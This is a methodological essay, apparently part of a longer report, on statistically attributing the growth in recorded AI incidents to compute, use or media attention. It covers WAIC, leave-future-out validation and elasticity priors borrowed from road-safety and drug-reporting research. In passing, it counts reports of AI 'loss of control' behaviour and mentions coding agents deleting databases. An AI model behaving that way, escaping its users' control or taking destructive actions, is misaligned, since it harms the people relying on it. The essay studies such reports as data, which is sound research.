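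The regression treats each day as independent, and the paper reports no check for serial dependence. This omission is more serious and works in the opposite direction. A new model or a widely shared story can raise the number of posts for a week. If r is the correlation between neighbouring days' residuals, the standard error of a trend should be multiplied by roughly √((1 + r) / (1 − r)). An r of about 0.33 would move the p-value from 0.006 to above 0.05. If the refit did exaggerate the noise, r would have to be about 0.7 to do the same.

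The regression also omits the number of people using AI agents and how much they use them. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several developers released more agentic models during the study. Epoch AI estimates that token use grows about tenfold a year, which is 0.0063 a day in natural logarithms. If incidents rise in proportion to tokens, this growth would account for about four-fifths of the remaining trend of 0.008 a day. The comparison is rough because worldwide token use is a poor measure of what X users do with agents, and the post volumes may already reflect some of the growth in use.

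Post volume is also an imperfect measure of reporting. Users may have become more likely to post a clear screenshot, which would raise the number of incidents without raising the number of posts. Slightly better evidence could have added many incidents, because 516 of the 698 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. But incidents prompt posts just as they prompt searches, so holding post volume fixed may remove part of a real increase.

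The evidence therefore supports the claim that well-documented reports on X of AI misbehaviour rose much faster than general discussion of it, but it doesn't show that AI systems became more likely to misbehave in any given use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this, listing wider deployment of agents, heavier use and changes in reporting as other possible explanations for the rise.

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives CLTR's figures as 158 incidents for June 2026 and 306 for July. There were 338 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an AIM entry that records news of the July figure as a separate incident, so the surge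 also added to AIM's press-based count.

Incidents rose from 5.3 a day in June to 9.9 a day in July, an increase much too large to be chance variation in independent counts. But July's rate only matched the 10.0 a day at the end of the original study. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month from the end of the study, July would have had about 1,900. At 27% a month, it would have had about 950.

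If CLTR counted the same way throughout, the lower June figure is more informative than the steep rise over the winter. Nothing suggests that the use of AI agents or the compute behind them halved between March and June. Something else must have lowered the count, perhaps fixes to particular products or less interest in posting about them. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to discuss problems openly.

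## Comparing candidate explanations with WAIC

An analyst with several candidate causes can fit a separate model for each and compare how well the models would predict new incident counts. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), introduced by Sumio Watanabe in 2010, estimates this predictive accuracy from a single fit of each model. For a series like the AIID's, the models score nearly the same, and when one does score better, the reason may have little to do with whether it includes the right cause.

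### From posterior draws to a score

The formula is

WAIC = −2(lppd − p_WAIC)

The log pointwise predictive density (lppd) measures how probable the observed counts are under the fitted model. It overstates how well the model would predict new counts, because the analyst fitted the model to the observed ones. The penalty, p_WAIC, corrects for this. A lower WAIC means better expected predictions. The factor −2 is a convention from older criteria. Some works, including *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015), omit it, which makes a higher score better.

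Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, set out the calculation. For the fourteen yearly AIID counts it would go as follows:

1. Fit the model and draw, say, 4,000 sets of coefficients from the posterior.
2. For each set and each year, calculate the probability of that year's recorded count if those coefficients were right. This gives 56,000 probabilities.
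3. For each year, average the 4,000 probabilities and take the logarithm. The sum over all years is lppd.
4. For each year, take the logarithms of the 4,000 probabilities and calculate their variance. The sum over all years is p_WAIC.
5. Subtract the penalty from lppd and multiply by −2.

In symbols, with y_i for the count in year i, θ_s for the s-th set of coefficients and S for the number of sets,

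lppd = Σ_i log[(1/S) Σ_s p(y_i | θ_s)]

p_WAIC = Σ_i Var_s[log p(y_i | θ_s)]

The variance works as a penalty because a flexible model's coefficients are uncertain, so the probability of a given count varies a lot from draw to draw. For an ordinary regression with plenty of data, p_WAIC is close to the number of coefficients.

With flat priors, the Poisson regression of the three AIID counts (149, 233 and 362) on the invented café chain has an lppd of −11.68 and a penalty of 0.75, so WAIC is −2(−11.68 − 0.75), or 24.9. The penalty is well below 2, the number of coefficients, partly because there are only three counts. More than half of it, 0.40, comes from the 2025 count. Vehtari and colleagues found in simulations that WAIC becomes unreliable when the variance for any single data point exceeds 0.4, so this example is at the limit.

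WAIC approximates leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out each count in turn, refits the model to the others, and scores its prediction of the missing count. Watanabe proved that the two agree in large samples, but for the three AIID counts, leave-one-out gives about 26.0 on the same scale, so WAIC is too optimistic by about 1.1 points.

Vehtari and colleagues compared WAIC with exact leave-one-out cross-validation on several real datasets. One was about the size of an AIID regression, with 21 daily measurements from a chemical plant and three covariates. They also tested Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), which reweights the posterior draws to approximate a refit. On the chemical plant data, the typical error before multiplying by −2 was 0.68 for WAIC and 0.21 for PSIS. Quadrupling the number of draws nearly halved the PSIS error but only reduced WAIC's to 0.67, because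 most of WAIC's error was bias.

PSIS also produces a warning number, Pareto k̂, for each data point. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran 37 combinations of models and datasets 100 times each and concluded that PSIS can be trusted only if every k̂ is below 0.7. Even refitting the model for each data point can give a wrong answer, for instance when the left-out point is an outlier, but their new diagnostic flags such cases. Fourteen refits of a small regression take little time, so an analyst of yearly AIID counts does not need WAIC's speed and can use leave-one-out directly.

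WAIC is particularly unsuited to the drifting-level model, because each year has its own level and only one count to determine it. If the yearly steps have a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance for a count of 233 is about 0.42, already over the limit. An analyst who allows for drift, as a trending series requires, can't rely on WAIC to compare the results.

### How large a difference has to be

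WAIC values are meaningful only when compared between models of exactly the same counts. In the café example, each count adds about 8 points to the score, so a model that drops one, perhaps because its covariate is lagged by a year, would look about 8 points better just for leaving it out. It would also be misleading to compare a model of the original 2024 count of 233 with a model of the later count of 265. A regression on log R is not comparable with a Poisson model of R either, because it assigns densities on a different scale.

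To see how uncertain a difference is, the analyst compares the models year by year. Suppose that a compute model and a use model have the following invented differences in log predictive density over five years, after subtracting each year's penalty: 0.9, −0.4, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.8. Positive values favour compute. The sum is 1.4. Its standard error is

√(n × variance of the differences) = √(5 × 0.517) = 1.6

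The compute model is ahead by 2.8 points on the WAIC scale, but the standard error is 3.2, so the difference is too uncertain to show which of the two models predicts better. If later years followed the same pattern, the lead would take about 26 years to reach twice its standard error.

Even that standard error is probably too small. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) identifies three situations in which the usual formula fails: the models make similar predictions, the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or there are few observations. A comparison of causes for the AIID count probably involves all three. Compute and use imply nearly the same growth, the 2022 count is low because collection faltered, and there are only fourteen counts.

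Comparisons can be especially misleading when the models make similar predictions. Sivula and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 128 observations and compared two models that predicted about equally well. The estimated difference between the models was strongly and negatively correlated with the true difference, so when a dataset made one model look unusually good, that model tended to do worse on new data. In some cases this problem remains however large the dataset becomes.

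*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) suggests particular care when the difference in log predictive density is below about 4, or 8 points of WAIC. The invented lead of 2.8 points is far below that.

Looking at which data points produce a model's lead also helps. Vehtari and colleagues compared two models of whether households in Bangladesh would switch to a neighbour's well to avoid arsenic. One model was ahead by 16.4, with a standard error of 4.4, and a plot showed that the lead came from 10 to 15 households that had high arsenic levels but did not want to switch. For AI incidents, an analyst should check whether the lead disappears without the 2022 data. If it does, the ranking reflects how the models fit a gap in data collection.

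### Why steady growth ends in a tie

Even a perfect calculation could not rank causes that grow steadily together. Suppose that log compute and log use are both exact linear functions of time:

log C_t = c + g_C × t

log N_t = d + g_N × t

Solving the second equation for t and substituting into the first gives

log C_t = c + (g_C / g_N) × (log N_t − d)

The compute model, log E[R_t] = α + β_C log C_t, then becomes

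log E[R_t] = [α + β_C(c − d × g_C / g_N)] + β_C(g_C / g_N) × log N_t

This is the use model, with the expression in square brackets as its constant and β_C × g_C / g_N as its elasticity β_N. Every pair of coefficients in one model therefore has a counterpart in the other that gives the same expected count in every year, so the two are the same model written in different units.

WAIC depends only on the probabilities p(y_i | θ_s). The priors match if the analyst converts the prior on α and β_C by the same formulas. Partner coefficients then have the same posterior probability and give every count the same likelihood, so lppd, p_WAIC and therefore WAIC are the same for both models. Flat priors match automatically. For other priors, subtracting each covariate's mean first keeps the constant the same in both models, so only the elasticity needs converting. Log compute grows by 1.609 a year and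 log use by 1.479, so a prior on β_C with a standard deviation of 0.50 becomes a prior on β_N with a standard deviation of 0.54. If the priors don't match, the scores can differ, but only because of the priors.

A regression on time alone also has the same WAIC, as does one on cafés. With flat priors, all of these models have a WAIC of 24.9 on the three AIID counts if compute and use grow at exactly constant rates. WAIC can show that a model with growth beats one without it, but that is already obvious from the counts.

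Including both compute and use in one model doesn't help. The expected counts depend only on the combined growth, g_C β_C + g_N β_N, so if the prior on that sum matches the prior on growth in the simpler models, WAIC is again the same. The second covariate doesn't raise the penalty, which measures uncertainty about the probabilities of the counts, because changing the two coefficients without changing the sum leaves those probabilities the same.

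### What breaks the tie

Real covariates don't grow at perfectly constant rates, so their scores differ slightly. A Poisson regression of the three AIID counts on OpenAI's data-centre capacity scores about 0.05 points worse than the regression on the invented cafés. This is because the cafés grow at a constant rate and the AIID count happened to grow at a nearly constant one, whereas capacity grew a little faster in the second year.

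Measurement error can have a larger effect. If compute drives incidents with an elasticity of 0.3, but each year's compute estimate is off by about 20%, the errors shift the expected count by about 6%. Chance variation in a count of 233 is about 6.6%, so the errors nearly double the model's unexplained variance. This lowers the compute model's log predictive density by about 0.4 a year. If true compute grew steadily, the smooth café series would score about 4 WAIC points better than the badly measured compute series over five such years, even though compute is the true cause.

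The quality of the data therefore affects the ranking. A covariate interpolated between a few known dates is smoother than the real series, which may improve its score. If incidents grow unevenly and a carefully measured covariate follows the same ups and downs over many years, a better score is evidence of a link, though a common cause could still explain the link.

### Good predictors that are not causes

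WAIC estimates how well a model predicts, and a good predictor may be an effect of incidents or share a cause with them. The best single covariate for the AIID count might well be the count from the OECD's AIM, since both databases draw on news about the same events, but the AIM count does not cause incidents. Articles about AI harm would also predict the AIID count well, because incidents produce articles and editors use articles to find incidents.

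A real cause can also predict poorly. Suppose that doubling compute makes each use 13% less risky but also increases use by 15%. The two effects cancel, so a model with compute as its only covariate would predict no better than one with only a constant, even though compute affects both risk and use.

Statisticians who developed these methods do not judge models by predictive accuracy alone. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, note that they might prefer a model with a higher expected prediction error. McLatchie and Vehtari point out that coefficients can sometimes answer a question more sharply than predictive scores, if the coefficients have a causal interpretation and the covariates are not collinear (do not move together). They often consider it safer to select models by predictive performance when the covariates are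 collinear. That is sensible for forecasting, where it hardly matters which of two interchangeable covariates the model includes, but the purpose of attribution is to choose between them.

Trying many covariates makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose that K useless covariates all predict equally well, and that each one's measured lead over a baseline has a standard error of 1.6. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of them will, on average, appear to lead by the following amounts:

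| Models tried (K) | Expected lead of the best (log predictive density) | In WAIC points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Eight measures of compute and use, each with or without a one-year delay and with or without a time trend, already give 32 models. The inflation is smaller if the models' errors are correlated, as they would be for covariates with similar trends.

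McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the inflation using the same idea, the expected value of the largest of several noisy estimates, and then subtract it. Their method needs only ordinary cross-validation output. They stress that the inflation is often harmless, for example when one model is much better than the rest. An analyst comparing causes of AI incidents is unlikely to find one model that far ahead, and should at least report how many models they tried, because a reader who sees only the best one can't make the correction.

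### Scoring predictions in order of time

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts a missing year from the years on both sides of it, and WAIC shares this feature. Filling a gap in a series is easier than forecasting the next value, so a leave-one-out score is little guide to how well a model forecasts far ahead. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) uses a simulated series of 2,000 values in which each value keeps 90% of the previous one's distance from the average and adds a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. For such a series, the standard deviation of the prediction error is about 0.74 if both neighbours are known, 1 if only the past is known, and 2.15 for a forecast ten steps ahead.

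Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, recommend predicting each value only from earlier ones. The analyst fits the model to the first L values, scores its prediction of the next one, adds that value to the data and repeats:

leave-future-out score = Σ_{i=L}^{T−1} log p(y_{i+1} | y_1, …, y_i)

T is the length of the series, and a higher score is better. Bürkner and colleagues tested six kinds of series, each with 200 values. Leave-one-out overstated forecasting skill for every kind except a constant level with independent noise, most of all for series with a trend. For 98 years of water levels in Lake Huron, leave-one-out gave a score of −88.9 and leave-future-out gave −93.5. That gap of 4.6 is larger than many of the differences people use to choose between models.

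To limit the number of refits, Bürkner and colleagues reweight the existing posterior draws with PSIS and refit only when k̂ exceeds 0.7. With this method, the Lake Huron model needed three refits for 78 predictions and scored −93.6, almost the same as with the exact method. Refitting every time would be easy with fourteen AIID counts, and the much bigger problem is the small number of predictions. Bürkner and colleagues began with 20 to 25 values in the shorter series, more than the AIID has altogether. Starting after ten years would leave four predictions, for 2022 to 2025. The low 2022 count would be hard to predict and would then distort the forecast for 2023.

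Leave-future-out cross-validation also cannot distinguish between steadily growing covariates. The compute and use models have the same posterior after any number of years if their priors match, so they make the same next forecast and get the same score. If fitted to the 2023 and 2024 counts, the compute, use and café models would all have predicted about 364 incidents for 2025, when the actual count was 362.

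The forecasts differ only when the covariates' growth rates diverge. If training compute just doubled in the following year while use kept growing as before, the compute model would predict about 438 incidents and the use model about 564. With the clustering parameter k at 20, as in earlier examples, chance would give each forecast a standard deviation of at least 100, so one such year would probably not be enough to choose between the models. The analyst would also need to know that year's compute and use, so this comparison tests the relationship between the series, not the ability to forecast incidents in advance.

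### A correction for dependent data

Kadhem (2026), in *On WAIC for Dependent Data*, takes a different approach and changes the penalty. The standard penalty adds up the variance of each year's log-likelihood separately. Kadhem's covariance-corrected WAIC uses the variance of the total log-likelihood, which also includes the covariance between every pair of years:

p_CC = Var[Σ_t l_t] = Σ_t Var[l_t] + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov[l_i, l_j]

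Here l_t is the log-likelihood of the count in year t given the earlier counts, and the variances and covariances are over the posterior draws. On long series, leaving out pairs of years that are far apart can save time.

The paper's guarantees assume that the series is stationary and that dependence between values fades exponentially with the time between them. Kadhem acknowledges that the guarantees exclude non-stationary series, so they would not apply to the AIID count, which trends upwards.

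There is also a more basic problem. Kadhem claims that the corrected score equals ordinary WAIC when observations are independent given the coefficients, because all the covariances are then zero. A simple example shows that this is wrong. Take n independent observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ, a known variance of 1 and a flat prior on θ. The posterior for θ is normal, centred on the sample average ȳ with variance 1/n. Write θ = ȳ + δ. The log-likelihood of observation i is then

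l_i = constant + (y_i − ȳ)δ − δ²/2

The log-likelihood of observation i has posterior variance (y_i − ȳ)²/n + 1/(2n²). The sum of these variances over all observations averages 1 − 1/(2n) over repeated samples, so ordinary WAIC has a penalty of about 1 for one unknown coefficient. In the total log-likelihood, the terms linear in δ cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero, leaving only −nδ²/2. The variance of nδ² is 2 because it is the square of a standard normal variable, so the variance of the total is 2/4, or 1/2.

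For perfectly independent data, the corrected penalty is therefore half the ordinary one. Although the observations are independent once θ is known, their log-likelihoods all depend on the same uncertain θ, so they covary across posterior draws. In this example the covariances sum to about −1/2. Gelman and colleagues give the general result that, in large samples, the total log-likelihood of a regular model with k coefficients is a constant minus half a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom. Its variance is therefore k/2, while the ordinary penalty approaches k.

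Kadhem argues that ordinary WAIC underestimates complexity when data are dependent, but in his simulations of models with hidden states, the corrected penalties are smaller than the ordinary ones. For the true two-state model, the full corrected version gives a penalty of 3.62, compared with 5.98 for ordinary WAIC. For a three-parameter model of share-price volatility, he reports a penalty of 10,499, although theory suggests a value in single figures. Kadhem attributes this to strong dependence, but a calculation error is more likely.

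The evidence for better model selection is weak too. The paper reports that its method chose the right model in 93.3% of 100 simulated datasets, which is impossible because any share of 100 datasets is a whole percentage. It states that WAIC favours larger models for the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, but in its table WAIC is lowest for the two-state model that the new method also chooses. The caption to a hold-out test reads "Values are illustrative; actual results should be substituted." Analysts of incident data should use leave-future-out validation instead, even though it yields few predictions.

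### Forecasts based on time alone

Two forecasts of AI incidents show how well a model can predict without including any causes. At an AI forecasting hackathon in 2025, a team fitted a Poisson regression to the AIID's yearly totals, with time as the only covariate. The model included a change in trend at 2021, allowed some flexibility in the curve and gave more weight to recent years. The team compared it with a naive baseline that scaled up the average of the last three years by recent growth. They tested both models on 2022 to 2024, fitting them each time only to earlier years.

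The regression's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the baseline. But the three years disagree:

| Year | Recorded at the time | Regression forecast | Regression error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |

The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the regression's lead comes entirely from 2024. The lead averages 10.7 incidents with a standard error of about 17, too uncertain to show that the regression forecasts better. The team also adjusted the width of its 90% prediction intervals until they contained all three test results, so those years are not an independent check on the intervals.

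The regression's median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, about 17% below the 362 that the AI Index later reported. The earlier forecasts were also all too low, which suggests that the model was slow to pick up faster growth. Part of the 2025 shortfall probably came from the data, since the team's copy of the AIID had 215 incidents for 2024 and the AI Index had 233. Repeating the previous year's growth rate would have given 310 with the team's figure and 364 with the AI Index figure.

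The model forecasts 1,902 incidents for 2030, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. Even an accurate forecast would not identify a cause, because any steadily growing covariate could replace time in the model. The model did not include media coverage, which the team suggested using in future work to distinguish changes in harm from changes in reporting.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) forecasts the OECD's monthly counts of incidents and hazards by exponential smoothing, which extends a series from its own past values and gives recent ones more weight. The counts ran from January 2018 to October 2024, before the OECD began classifying with language models, and peaked at 844 a month. The paper presents three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 a month with unchecked adoption, about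 1,000 with moderate growth, and fewer than at present under strong regulation. The forecasting method it describes includes no measure of adoption or regulation, so the link between them and the three curves is an assumption. Even an accurate forecast would not confirm that link.

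## Setting elasticity priors from mechanisms and published estimates

If compute, use and media attention all grow steadily, no score computed from the incident counts can separate their effects, but information from outside the series might. A Bayesian regression includes this information as a prior on each elasticity, and when the covariates trend together, the result depends heavily on those priors. An analyst can derive a prior from how the cause works or take one from a field that has measured something similar.

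### Use and the counting argument

The expected number of incidents is the number of uses, N, times the risk per use, λ, so doubling N doubles it and the elasticity is exactly 1. This holds even if the uses are not independent. A flaw that causes fifty incidents at once makes the count less predictable, but expected values still add.

The argument does require risk per use and reporting probability to stay constant as use grows. If they change,

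β_N = 1 + ε_λ + ε_p

where ε_λ and ε_p (epsilon) are the percentage changes in risk per use and in reporting probability that go with 1% more use.

Learning pushes the elasticity below 1. Suppose people learn enough from each doubling of use to lower the risk per use by 20%. Then ε_λ is log 0.8 / log 2, or −0.32, and β_N is 0.68. If journalists also tire of familiar failures, so that the reporting probability falls by 10% with each doubling, ε_p is −0.15 and β_N drops to 0.53. Safeguards have the same effect as learning if developers add them because use has grown, but safeguards they would have added anyway belong in the time trend.

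For the elasticity of actual incidents to exceed 1, risk per use has to rise with use. This could happen if late adopters are less careful than early ones, or if AI systems interact. Suppose some incidents come from single systems, in proportion to N, and others from encounters between pairs of systems, in proportion to N²:

incidents = aN + bN²

The elasticity is then 1 + s, where s is the share of incidents that come from encounters. If a tenth of incidents involve two AI agents misleading each other, the elasticity is 1.1. But encounters grow with N² only if each agent meets more agents as the total grows. If each agent deals with five others regardless of the total, the elasticity stays at 1.

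The elasticity also depends on how use is measured. ChatGPT's messages grew 5.8-fold in a year and its users about threefold. If incidents are proportional to messages, their elasticity with respect to users over such a year is log 5.8 / log 3, or 1.6. With respect to tokens, which grew about tenfold, it is 0.76. Setting the prior at 1 for messages, users and tokens alike would therefore be inconsistent.

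### Road crashes and traffic volume

Road-safety researchers have estimated this kind of elasticity for decades. Elvik and Bjørnskau (2017), in *Safety-in-numbers*, reviewed 26 studies of crashes between motor vehicles and cyclists or pedestrians. Most of the studies fit a model of the form

crashes = constant × V^β₁ × W^β₂ × other factors

where V is the volume of motor traffic and W is the number of cyclists or pedestrians. In logarithms, this is the same kind of regression as the one for AI incidents.

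| Traffic volume | Pooled elasticity (95% interval) | Range of individual estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.62) | 0.05 to 1.27 |
| Cyclists | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.53) | 0.09 to 0.67 |
| Pedestrians | 0.51 (0.40 to 0.63) | 0.18 to 0.79 |

With an elasticity of 0.51, doubling the number of pedestrians raises crashes by 42% and lowers the risk to each pedestrian by 29%, an effect researchers call safety in numbers. An update by Elvik and Goel (2019), also called *Safety-in-numbers*, found even lower pooled elasticities, about 0.40 for all groups of road users.

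Each of these crashes involves a motor vehicle and a pedestrian, and each elasticity holds the volume of the other party fixed. If both volumes double, crashes roughly double, because the elasticities add up to 1.01. The estimates therefore don't show that the elasticity of AI incidents with respect to use is 0.4 or 0.5. When a chatbot gives its user bad medical advice, there is no second volume to hold fixed. Deepfake fraud is closer to the road case, because it needs a swindler and a victim, and the number of potential victims grows slowly.

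Leaving out one party can distort the estimate for the other. In a Swedish study of urban streets, the elasticity for motor vehicles was 0.93 in a model that omitted the count of cyclists and 0.76 in a broadly similar model that included it.

The evidence compares different junctions, streets or cities, so a shared upward trend over time cannot produce a spurious correlation in it. But junctions with many cyclists may also have better cycle lanes or more experienced riders. Elvik and Goel conclude that the data cannot show whether safety in numbers is causal, and adding cyclists to a junction might not make it safer. An elasticity for growth over time could therefore be quite different.

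The elasticity also does not seem to be constant. Elvik (2017) found a stronger safety-in-numbers effect where there were few pedestrians or cyclists than where there were many, the opposite of what he expected. The use index for AI rose 19-fold in two years, so a single elasticity for the whole period is a strong assumption.

The elasticity may also depend on severity. Elvik and Bjørnskau cite a Dutch study of cyclists who crashed without hitting anyone else, in which the elasticities were 0.52 for deaths, 0.76 for hospital admissions and 0.80 for self-reported minor injuries. A later study found no such pattern. Incident databases mostly record cases serious or strange enough for the press to cover, so an elasticity for these cases may not apply to everyday errors.

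### Media attention and drug reactions

A simple model of how journalists find incidents gives a prior for media attention. Suppose they come across incidents at random, at a rate proportional to the amount of AI coverage, M. The chance that at least one of them finds a given incident is

p = 1 − e^(−aM)

where a is a constant. The elasticity of p with respect to M is aM / (e^(aM) − 1). It is 0.95 when the press finds 10% of incidents, 0.69 at 50% and 0.26 at 90%, because extra journalists increasingly find incidents that others already have. This mechanism therefore implies an elasticity between 0 and 1. It would be near 0 if the extra coverage were about share prices, or if the database's editors had no time to add more entries. It could exceed 1 if publicity also led victims to come forward.

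Drug safety offers evidence on that last possibility, since regulators rely on voluntary reports from patients and doctors. Surges of reports after publicity are common and are known as notoriety bias. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists this bias among the reasons such reports can mislead.

In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) studied a surge in adverse reaction reports in New Zealand, where 45,000 patients had switched to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. Before any news coverage, the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month. The average rose to 25.5 after newspaper stories in early 2018 and to 79 during four months with television coverage, then fell back. The patients had switched the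 year before, so growth in use is unlikely to explain the 13-fold rise.

Calculating an elasticity from this also requires the percentage increase in attention. If attention rose 20-fold, the elasticity would be log 13.2 / log 20, or 0.86. If it rose 100-fold, the elasticity would be 0.56. If there was no coverage to begin with, the percentage increase is undefined.

It is also unclear how much of the surge was a change in reporting. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. To the extent that patients really felt worse, publicity raised λ as well as p. News of an AI scam could similarly raise λ by giving other swindlers the idea.

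Researchers have disagreed in the same way about an earlier case. About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking the thyroid drug Eltroxin when its formulation changed in 2007. According to bpac NZ, which advises on prescribing, the monitoring centre had received 462 reports by 4 August 2008, 419 of them after media coverage in mid-June. The daily rate rose nearly 50-fold. MacKrill and colleagues cite the case as another drug scare. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue that patients were finally reporting reactions that usually go unrecorded.

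We can test such explanations with a prior on the level of p, because p cannot exceed 1. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* cites an estimate that about 6% of adverse drug events reach reporting systems. If p starts at 6%, better reporting could raise the count at most about 17-fold. That could explain the whole venlafaxine surge, but not the whole Eltroxin surge unless p started lower or patients were also reporting reactions from earlier months.

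Researchers wrote about both cases because the surges were dramatic. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, studied US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safety alerts more generally. For 43 drugs, they compared the change in reports after the real alert with the change after a sham date five quarters earlier. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates. They rose by at least half after seven real alerts and seven sham dates.

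That is evidence against a large average effect, but the control is weak. For reactions named in the alerts, reports over the following year rose by at least half in 17 of 61 cases after the real alert and in 33 after the sham date. Reports were probably already rising in the year before the FDA acted, and may have prompted it to act, so the sham dates do not show what would have happened without an alert. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., which analysed such reports as a business and so had an interest in finding them reliable.

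The drug evidence suggests that publicity often has little effect on reporting and occasionally has a huge one. A single elasticity describes this pattern poorly, although it is reasonable for yearly totals, in which many small stories average out. An analyst of monthly data should account for occasional surges separately.

### Compute as the sum of three effects

Compute affects reported incidents through use, risk per use and reporting. Because log E[R] = log N + log λ + log p, its total elasticity is the sum of three parts:

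total elasticity = γ + ρ + π

As before, γ is the elasticity of use with respect to compute. The elasticity of risk per use is ρ (rho), and the elasticity of reporting probability is π (pi, here only a label). This formula also lets media attention change, which the earlier formula for the total effect does not.

No clean measurement of γ exists. Dividing the yearly log growth of the use index by that of training compute gives 1.479 / 1.609 = 0.92, but this is a ratio of two trends. The mechanism suggests a lower figure, since many people use free versions that run on weaker models.

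ρ has some measured basis, because developers and researchers can give the same tasks to models of different sizes and count the errors. Most errors in tests harm nobody, however, and ordinary accuracy tests leave out misuse, where a more capable model may do more damage. Even the sign of ρ is uncertain.

π has hardly any measured basis. Large model releases attract journalists, and databases such as AIM now find incidents with language models, which better hardware makes cheaper to run. Both effects are probably positive but small.

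Suppose an analyst sets γ at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, ρ at 0 with 0.4, and π at 0.05 with 0.1. These values are illustrations. If the three errors are independent, the total is centred on 0.45 with a standard deviation of

√(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.51

Splitting compute's effect into parts makes the assumptions visible, but the total is still imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 1.45, so doubling compute could cut reported incidents by about a third or nearly triple them. The interval is wider still if the products that attract the most new users are also the riskiest, because errors in γ and ρ are then positively correlated.

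This total of 0.45 is a suitable prior for β_C only in a regression that leaves out use and media attention. In a regression that includes them, β_C covers only the direct effect, so a prior of 0.45 would count the effect through use twice.

### What marketing analysts do

Marketing analysts have a practical way to handle covariates that rise together. A marketing-mix model is a regression of sales on a company's spending on television, search advertising and other channels. Companies raise most of these budgets before Christmas, when people would buy more anyway, so analysts cannot tell from the sales record how much each channel or the season contributed.

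Some companies therefore run an experiment on one channel and use the result as its prior. Suppose a company halves its television advertising in randomly chosen regions, and sales there fall 3% relative to the other regions, with a standard error of one percentage point. These figures are invented. The elasticity is

log 0.97 / log 0.5 = 0.044

with a standard error of about 0.015. Random choice of regions means that neither Christmas nor the other channels can explain the difference, so the prior contains information that the sales trend does not.

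The experiment measures sales only while it runs, so it misses any later effect. The result of halving a budget is also weak evidence about the effect of tripling it. An analyst would therefore normally widen the prior's standard deviation before applying the result to another year or another level of spending.

An AI company could estimate ρ in much the same way, by giving randomly chosen users a model trained with five times the compute. If harmful outputs fell from 50 to 40 per million conversations, the estimate would be log 0.8 / log 5, or −0.14. With a million conversations in each group, the standard error would be 0.13, so the sign of ρ would still be somewhat uncertain even after an experiment this large, but the result would be far better evidence than any ratio of growth rates.

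### Rules for borrowing an estimate

A borrowed estimate should come from a similar mechanism and use the same unit as the covariate, or the analyst should convert it. Drivers who see cyclists every day learn to look for them, and people who see deepfakes every day may learn to doubt videos, so the road estimates are somewhat relevant to deepfake fraud, but they have little relevance to coding agents that delete databases.

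The prior also has to be wider than the published interval. A pooled estimate's interval describes the average across studies, while the analyst needs a plausible range for a new setting. For motor vehicles, the average has a standard error of about 0.06, but the individual estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.27, partly from sampling error. Moving from roads to AI adds uncertainty that no road study can measure. If the analyst puts this at 0.3, the standard deviation of the prior is

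√(0.06² + 0.27² + 0.3²) = 0.41

A prior centred on 0.50 with this spread has a 95% interval from −0.30 to 1.30. This interval includes the value of 1 from the counting argument, which the published interval of 0.38 to 0.62 excludes.

The prior's centre should also be lower to allow for selective publication. If the true elasticity is 0.3, each study has a standard error of 0.3, and journals print only significant positive results, the published estimates will average about 0.75. Elvik and Bjørnskau checked for missing studies by testing whether the estimates were lopsided, and found no sign of bias for motor vehicles or pedestrians. For cyclists, the test indicated massive bias when they included one outlying estimate and none when they left it out, so the cyclist result offers little reassurance.

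Extreme estimates also need a check for omitted variables. In one analysis, Elvik obtained elasticities of just 0.05 for motor vehicles, 0.07 for pedestrians and 0.12 for cyclists. He warned that omitted variables could have affected these estimates, because the model explained only 21% of the systematic variation in crashes.

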